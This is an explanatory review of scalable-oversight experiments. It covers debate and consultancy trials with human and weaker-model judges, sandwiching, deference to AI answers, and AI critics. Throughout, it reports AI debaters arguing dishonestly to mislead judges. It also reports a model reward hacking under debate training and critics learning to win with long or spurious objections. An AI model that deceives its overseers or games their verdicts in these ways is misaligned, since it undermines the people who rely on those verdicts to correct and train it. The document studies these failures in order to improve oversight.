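Individual judges' accuracy varied widely around the average in the trial by Michael and colleagues. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. If both halves judged the same number of debates, the other half averaged at most about 78%. Some of this variation is luck, since the 19 judges shared 154 debates, or only about eight each. But an average judge would have roughly a 4% chance of getting 18 in a row right, so two such runs probably reflect some skill.

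The crowdworkers in the single-turn trial judged more questions, and those who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with arguments, with a correlation of 0.43. This suggests that some people are better at the task however the researchers present it. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed less in debates than in consultancies, where a dishonest consultant could fool some people much more easily than others.

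Crowdworkers who received immediate feedback improved slightly with practice, by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The improvement was similar with and without arguments, so they were probably getting used to the task rather than getting better at judging arguments. Spending longer on each question was not associated with higher accuracy.

These trials do not establish a minimum level of judge competence. Evidence for one would be debate helping stronger judges but failing to help, or harming, weaker judges on the same questions. In the closest available comparison, from the trial by Carro and colleagues, judges who started with less confidence gained about four percentage points more from debate than those who started with more, though this difference could easily be due to chance. People who start with more wrong answers also have more room to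 improve, so a fair test would need to account for that.

The weakest potential judges may never have taken part. The single-turn trial admitted only people who scored at least 90% on a reading test, and 151 of the 400 who took it failed. Khan and colleagues dropped 9 of their 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with the others and explained their verdicts. Most of the judges in the New York trial were experienced competitive debaters. Carro and colleagues were the least selective, but they kept only 507 of about 690 recruits, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. If the minimum competence is below that of the people who passed these filters, these trials could not have detected it.

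Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling up to six judges' verdicts on each question and giving confident ones more weight. Carro and colleagues put their judges in groups of three, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. But in groups where most judges had started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. As Condorcet's theorem would suggest, voting helps little when judges are wrong more often than right.

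### What judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and often found several causes for one mistake. In 38% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 17% the judge had misread the question, as happened with P and BPP.

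Judges were less often at fault when the debaters were AIs. Khan and colleagues found that the judge had been inattentive in 25% of mistaken verdicts and misled by intuition in only 5%. In 67%, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, even though the story usually contained a better one. This suggests that most of these judges could have been more accurate with better debaters.

These kinds of mistake have different implications for a minimum level of overseer competence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Overlooking a clear argument is a mistake of the second kind, and more time or a second reader might prevent it. A judge who reads a quotation carefully but can't tell that it is misleading has carried out a check that was too weak, and rereading the quotation won't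 help. Overall accuracy combines the two, so two groups of judges who both score 84% may need different help.

Mistakes do less damage if judges know when they are unsure, because developers can discard doubtful verdicts. Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, too cautious. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In the two-turn trial, Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges earned the most by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. With arguments and counter-arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%.

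Other judges were too confident, particularly when they felt most certain. In the New York trial, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, and Rahman and colleagues found the worst overconfidence among judges who were more than 80% sure. Consultancy made overconfidence worse. In the technology trial, a consultant raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell below 50%. After debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy improved too.

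### Covering half the chessboard

Human judges were most accurate, at 84% and 88%, in trials where they were not allowed to read the story in question, though they were capable of reading it. Everyone who had checked these questions with the full text and unlimited time had answered them correctly. The judges therefore lacked information rather than skill, and the debaters supplied that information.

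Debate trials that hide a story from the judge show that people can judge well when the deciding evidence is a few sentences of plain English. These judges lack information, but they can use it once they see it. An overseer of highly capable AI may instead have the whole of a proof or program in view and be unable to tell whether it is right. The trials don't test whether debate can help in that position.

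The judges also depended on software that verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge couldn't find out, as with the coin that only the debaters saw. Much of what an AI knows about science comes from its training and not from a document it can quote, so this check won't always be available.

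Carro and colleagues avoided the hidden text, and their judges' final accuracy was far below 84%. The tasks differ in too many ways to explain the gap. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, and their questions required specialist facts more than long chains of reasoning. The P and BPP debate came closer to testing skill, as did Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks. Both were exercises in improving the debate rules and did not measure judges' accuracy.

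### Liars who could have tried harder

A judge's accuracy also depends on how well the debaters can lie. Irving and Askell warned that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even if more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. For AI training, the accuracy that matters is the judge's accuracy against debaters who have had every opportunity to discover what fools the judge.

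Suppose one in a thousand misleading arguments would fool a particular judge. A debater who tries 16 of them has about a 1.6% chance of finding one that works. A training run that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one and then reward the debater for using it again. A trial with the first debater would make the judge look safe despite this weakness.

The debaters in these trials were much closer to the first case. The students in New York competed for places on a leaderboard, but Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 arguments, but they used GPT-4-Turbo's preferences rather than those of the human judges. They add that their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so a deceptive model might argue differently. Rahman and colleagues, and Carro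 and colleagues, only instructed existing models to argue for an assigned side.

In the technology trial, the researchers also chose the false statements in advance. A debater who chose their own could look for a falsehood that most people already believe, as a liar does with the judge who thinks 91 is prime. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about average cases, not the worst cases a dishonest debater could find.

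Even a perfect record would not show that a judge can reliably resist a trained liar. A judge who has been right in 36 debates out of 36 could still have a true error rate as high as 8%, and that figure applies only to liars as skilled as those in the debates. Failures are more informative, because a judge who loses to an unpractised liar is unlikely to do better against a trained one. The strongest sign so far that some human judges are not good enough on some questions is that people who held a false belief about technology were still wrong more than half the time after a debate.

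## What happens when the judge is a weaker model?

Experimenters can replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the debaters. The human trials screened out the least able judges, but experimenters can choose a model as weak as they need. They can also have several models judge debates between the same AIs, which varies the judge's ability while keeping the debaters fixed. In these experiments, the weakest judges have often gained nothing from debate, and some have become less accurate. But judges' accuracy when working alone has not reliably predicted which of them will gain, and some did not gain because they were already about as good as their helper.

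If the debaters stay fixed, weakening the judge also widens the capability gap between the judge and the debaters. A judge that fails may therefore be too weak to judge any debate, which would suggest a competence floor, or only too weak to judge these debaters.

### Weaker, but not too weak

Khan and colleagues tested their debates about stories the judges could not read on both models and people. Model judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and debate raised this to 76%. Human judges also gained 28 points. In both cases, the debaters supplied information the judges lacked.

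Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested less capable judges. They used nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

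| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate has little or no advantage over direct answering for judges that are weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates. That looks like a competence floor, but it hasn't been confirmed. They tested debaters as weak as Gemma 7B only with the two Gemini models as judges, so nobody knows whether Gemma 7B would have done better judging debaters closer to its own level.

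Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues call that a weak comparison, because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they also looked at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. A consultant that had chosen wrongly convinced the judge about as often as one that had chosen rightly. In a debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected a few more right ones.

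A judge may also fail because it has had little practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models, since developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. They examined 12 mistakes that Gemini 1.5 Pro made as a judge of logic problems. Eleven were the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Training a model to judge debates might do more, so Gemma 7B's failure may not reflect a fixed limit.

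### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tried to predict which weaker judges would gain from debate. In their debates, one AI, the proposer, writes a solution. A second, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. After two rounds of comments, the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Consultancy works the same way without the critic, so the proposer defends its own work. Neither AI has to argue for an answer it considers wrong, and the judge can see the full problem and solution.

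The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. One model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge.

Accuracy can be misleading here because most of the solutions were correct. If 70 solutions out of 100 are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. It starts from an F1 score for each kind of solution:

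F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution approved, a false alarm is a wrong one approved, and a miss is a correct one rejected. For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution rejected, a false alarm is a correct one rejected, and a miss is a wrong one approved. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

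Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in three of the five pairings, though a later change of prompt cut one of those gains to 7 points. Debate made no detectable difference in the other two pairings. In the table, the critic's lead is the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge shown only the solution, calculated from the published scores and error counts. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

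| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Critic's lead over the judge | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 18 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 12 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 19 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
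| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 | −6 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 1 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a correct one changed little. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, reducing wrongful approvals is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections.

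The gain came almost entirely from the critic's first statement. In those three pairings, judges that saw only the solution and that statement agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. More text from the proposer's side did not produce the same gain. On code, a second independent consultant gave the larger Qwen judge no clear benefit and made the smaller one worse.

### Checking a claim or repeating it

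Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check.

One problem asked for a tree, a branching network of nodes, with a given total for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the examples in the question, found that the program got them right, and approved it. The critic then explained that the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5. The judge confirmed this, tried a total of 3, saw the program accept it, and changed its verdict.

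The gpt-oss judge had a similar chance on another problem and missed it. The critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right answer, but the program had no such rule. The judge ruled against the critic with 99% confidence.

Both judges that didn't benefit from a critic did less checking of their own when they had one. Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour, and no person checked its labels. Each figure for the code problems comes from a sample of 51 to 89 verdicts. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for a fall from about 75% to about 25%, but they could account for smaller differences.

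In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no useful lead and the judge did little checking, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters by itself. Qwen3-4B may be too weak a judge to use a good critic, or its critic, Qwen3.5-35B, may not have been good enough. The experiment didn't pair Qwen3-4B with the larger Qwen critic that helped Qwen3.5-35B as a judge.

### Why solo accuracy doesn't mark the floor

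Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet debate made it a much better judge. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems alone and gained nothing from debate. No single threshold for solo accuracy can therefore separate the judges that debate helps from those it doesn't across both tasks. A puzzle may be very hard to solve but fairly easy to check, because a proposed rule has to fit every example, whereas a program can pass every example in the question and still fail on an unusual input.

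On the programming problems alone, the judge that gained from debate was also the best solver, which would fit a floor between 59% and 65% of problems solved. But solving a problem and judging someone else's solution are different skills. When shown a solution with no discussion, gpt-oss-20B had a macro-F1 of 0.79, while its critic, Qwen3.5-35B, had only 0.66 despite solving more problems. This suggests that gpt-oss-20B was near an upper limit on the benefit of debate, not below a floor.

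Elasky and colleagues tested the upper limit more directly by giving the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. With consultancy, the stronger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.805, against 0.692 for the weaker judge. With debate, the two scored almost the same, 0.837 for the stronger judge and 0.833 for the weaker. The gain from debate was therefore only 3.3 points for the stronger judge, compared with 14.0 for the weaker, because the stronger judge already did well with consultancy.

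The judge's instructions also affected the size of the gain from debate. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. Without these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did better with consultancy, and its gain from debate halved to 7.3 points. The instructions seem to have led it to invent faults in sound programs. In one case it overruled both debaters because of a bug that an earlier line of the program prevented. Removing the same instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because software could read fewer of its verdicts. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain from debate was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

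Errors in the answer key can also make a judge look incompetent. In earlier debates run by Elasky and Nakasako, both sides proposed their own answers, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both sides were wrong. But when the team reviewed one set of programming problems from their early work, they found possible faults in 57% of its 1,140 problems. In one test, the expected answer for the number of days from 1 to 10 January inclusive was nine instead of ten.

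### The same judge on mathematics

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics in June and made the stronger claim that debate helps when the judge is "above a capabilities threshold". Five of the eight combinations of model and task now showed a gain over consultancy, including gpt-oss on mathematics, although gpt-oss had gained nothing on code.

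| Debater and judge, mathematics | Macro-F1, solution only | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 points, could be chance |

If a threshold explains these results, it has to differ between tasks, because the same gpt-oss judge was on one side of it for code and the other for mathematics. The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's benefit here, because reading the proposer's defence of its own work made all three judges worse than seeing the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate improved only the larger Qwen judge's score. It left gpt-oss's score unchanged and lowered Qwen3-4B's.

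Qwen3-4B is the best candidate for a judge below the minimum competence, since it failed on both tasks. But it is only one model, and the doubt about its critic remains.

Julian Michael, who led the earlier New York trial with human judges, raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes judges approve more, and a judge that strongly prefers one verdict gets a lower score. For example, if half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random and one that approves 90% at random are both right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40.

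Elasky and colleagues accepted that this could happen and calculated how much it mattered. On code, the larger Qwen judge approved 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, which differ by about one point, while the actual scores differed by 14. Accuracy also rose in all five combinations, as did Youden's J, which random guessing can't improve. The gains are therefore real, but macro-F1 can make them look large. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, macro-F1 rose by more than 15 points while accuracy rose by 2.5.

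Michael also objected that the debates aren't adversarial. Michael argued that a critic that may agree with the proposer is closer to an assistant for the person grading the work, and that scalable oversight needs to be tested with AIs that are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates are collaborative and said they want to test both kinds under training.

This objection matters more to the question of a competence floor. Elasky and colleagues think their judges were probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check both sides. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But in the pairings where adding a critic raised the judge's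 score, that score was also within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that always copied the critic would have done about as well.

A judge can do well by copying the critic when the critic is capable and honest. Copying requires almost no competence and gives no protection against a critic that lies, so these results can't show how competent a judge must be to resist a dishonest critic.

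### Judges from other families

Elasky and colleagues only paired judges with debaters from the same developer. A reader pointed out that such models might understand one another unusually well, which would help the judge, or share blind spots, which would hurt it. The researchers expected shared blind spots to have the stronger effect and said they would test this.

Carro and colleagues have since published a comparison across model families, though with debaters assigned to opposite sides. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of their questions about little-known technology, and eight models from five developers judged. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge from the debaters' own family, started at almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.2 and got worse, though the decline could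 be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could also be due to chance. All three small open models lost accuracy, but only Gemma-3-4B's loss was significant.

Judging alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within half a point of each other on the same questions, but they ended more than 11 points apart. Solo accuracy therefore didn't predict which judge would gain, even within a single task.

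Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, much as Kenton and colleagues found in 2024. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Their human judges don't fit the pattern well, since the gap was presumably widest for them and they still gained from debate. The model judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. That could explain why it barely affected the strong models, but not why Gemma-3-4B changed so many correct answers.

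Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave much harder questions to two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. They used two pairs of stronger models as experts and kept only questions on which exactly one expert was right. The judges averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate, but choosing at random between the experts' two answers would score 50%. With two independent consultants instead of a debate, the judges averaged 57.0%.

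The two judges in that average performed differently. With one pair of experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both judges scored 22.8% when answering alone. After the debates, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma-3-4B 46.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Gemma-3-4B scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, but both judges scored below 50% with both pairs of experts. GPT-4o-mini may have been good enough for the first set of questions but not the second, which would fit Irving and Askell's concern that the threshold could vary between questions.

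Jiang and colleagues got their best result, 62.1%, when they let the experts change their minds and look for the point on which they really disagreed. They also prove that, if the experts have a good sense of when they are right, this method is at least as accurate as debate below some level of judge ability. A judge with no ability can only guess between two opponents, but it can do better by accepting what the experts agree on if they agree on the truth more often than not. In the experiments the experts nearly always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. The theorem compares the two methods and doesn't show where debate stops helping. The method also removes most of the judge's work by trusting the experts, which it assumes are honestly looking for the answer.

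### When the debaters can learn from the judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they could not learn what fools a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

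When the judge saw only the AI's solution, its approval kept rising even after the solutions began to get worse. This is called reward hacking, where the AI learns to earn the reward without doing the task well. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and earned more reward whenever the judge rejected one. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. With debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards. The debate version learned more slowly by design, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking but not the higher peak.

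A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, and the AI learned to do so sooner. Adding a turn in which the AI replied to its critic made up for this. So whether the weaker judge was adequate depended on the rules. Similarly, the judge of handwritten digits did much better once the liar had to commit to an answer.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably end with the AI exploiting the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

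## Can non-experts with AI help judge work beyond their own ability?

The model judges that gained most from a critic may have done little more than copy it, and people can do the same. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, however little they know about the subject. When non-experts become more accurate with AI help, they may be judging the AI's work well or deferring to it, and the two can be told apart only in cases where the AI is wrong.

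### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers practise overseeing superhuman AI by working with models that already outperform most people, but not experts, at some task. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts only check the result at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups.

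Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated or false material. People with no medical training have to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. Like future overseers, they can't be certain that any decision is right, but here clinicians can evaluate the results afterwards. The eventual aim is a method that works the first time, with no experts to check it.

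Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other used the QuALITY stories from the debate trials, with a five-minute limit, though each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

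| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly did better than either people or the model alone. The methods they described look like real oversight. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately, resetting the conversation in between, to catch the model contradicting itself. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

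The non-experts also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Access to the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Even at maximum confidence, their pooled vote was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues ran a small experiment, with five participants for each task. They excluded the strongest participant from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% alone and so didn't need the model. They concede that this makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model, so none of them was plainly too weak to benefit.

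### Answer or defer

*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, offers another explanation of the exam results. It suggests that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. In the transcripts, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This pattern would be surprising if cross-examining the model had produced the improvement.

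The transcripts alone don't prove this, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the whole gain. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four choices. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their total is about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored.

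The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, less than the 76.8% that people achieved. The rule makes less sense for the stories because participants hadn't had time to read them and so had little knowledge of their own to use. The length of the conversation made no difference to their accuracy. Looking up quotations may have been what helped.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule can look like oversight. A person answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting half of those right. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones the person guesses.

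| Right answers (invented numbers) | 40 questions the person knows | 60 questions the person doesn't know | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model alone | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Person who answers or defers | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Better model alone | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Same person with the better model | 40 | 55 | 95 |

The person and the model together score 15 points higher than the person alone and 10 points higher than the model alone, yet the person hasn't detected a single error. The model would have been wrong on 10 of the questions the person knew, but the person never asked the model about those. It was wrong on 15 of the others, and the person accepted all 15 wrong answers.

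Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. The better model still makes five mistakes, all on the 60 questions where the person defers to it. The person's verdicts on those questions would also be useless for training, because a judge who approves everything is exactly at the break-even point for rewards.

The rule therefore works as long as the person knows something the model doesn't. The same person adds 10 points to one model's score and nothing to the next one's, so the requirement depends on both the person and the model, like a capability gap, and isn't a fixed minimum competence for the person.

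### Talking to the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, so that the rule would be of little use. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They told participants that the model was usually right and passed on the interrogation techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate.

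Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, and the rest scored 69%. Of these two groups, only the one that scored 69% was significantly below the model's 75%. The arguments had no clear effect on the overall result.

However, these people did more than defer to the model. By the published counts, they correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. They also failed to back about 100 of the 576 answers it had got right, so they scored lower than the model overall. Their verdicts still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they sided with the model on about 82% of its right answers and at most 63% of its wrong ones.

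Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden outside source or conversations that yielded nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or done both. Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

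Catching contradictions is a real skill, but it only works when the AI is inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a competent liar or a model that is consistently mistaken.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the AI against outside sources. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They first estimated the probability of each possible answer, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The researchers described GPT-4 as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then estimated again, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate. About half also received six research suggestions written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer.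 For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, for example, the suggestions included looking up the two verbs that differed between the options.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Among the first 67 people to finish, accuracy was slightly lower with suggestions (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in a second group of 39, who had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each right answer.

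More worryingly, reading the AI's answer made people more confident in it, and doing their own research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research wasn't useless, but on average it moved them in the wrong direction when there was an error to catch. Paying them for accuracy didn't prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes fit that explanation. One person who had settled on a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that disputed the AI and concluded that the AI must be right. Such a search provides weak evidence when the person searching might not recognise a contradiction.

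The suggestions were part of the problem. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that can't locate its own mistake can't reliably direct anyone else to it, much like the debaters who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

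### What lack of expertise costs

Other questions are much harder to research. GPQA, the science test that Jiang and colleagues used, has 448 four-option questions, which specialists wrote so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) repeats the results that Rein and colleagues reported when they introduced the test. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly after an average of more than half an hour of unrestricted searching. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

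Guessing would score 25%. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34%, while someone who knew 53% would score 65%. Intelligence, time and access to information made up for very little of the missing training.

The result shows how little these non-experts could contribute on their own. Under the answer-or-defer rule, they would answer about one question in eight and leave the rest to the AI. They had no AI help, so the result doesn't show that help fails below some level of knowledge. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared, and later models have improved substantially. Better models help non-experts who defer, but they make sandwiching harder because it needs experts who still outperform the model.

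### Pointing out the flaws

An AI can also help by listing possible flaws in a piece of work and leaving the person to judge it. This is a simple form of recursive reward modeling, and researchers at OpenAI tested it before most of the debate trials.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. One text was a story about a quiet king called Steve, and the summary described its setting as a medieval kingdom. The model's criticism was that the setting is a video game, since the king is called "Minecraft Steve" in the text. Anyone who knows the game can confirm this quickly, but a tired reader might easily miss it.

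Checkers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws in the summaries. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and checkers with help found the intended flaws 50% more often. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided checkers found in total, which implies that they added only about half as many of their own as unaided checkers did. The model may have already listed the obvious flaws, but checkers may also have looked less hard.

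Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more useful criticisms, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that a model's ability to explain flaws was catching up with its ability to tell good answers from bad. A model may therefore detect a flaw without describing it, and a person who depends on its criticisms won't hear about it.

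Computer code is a harder test because reading it takes training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, which gave the researchers a list of known errors. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

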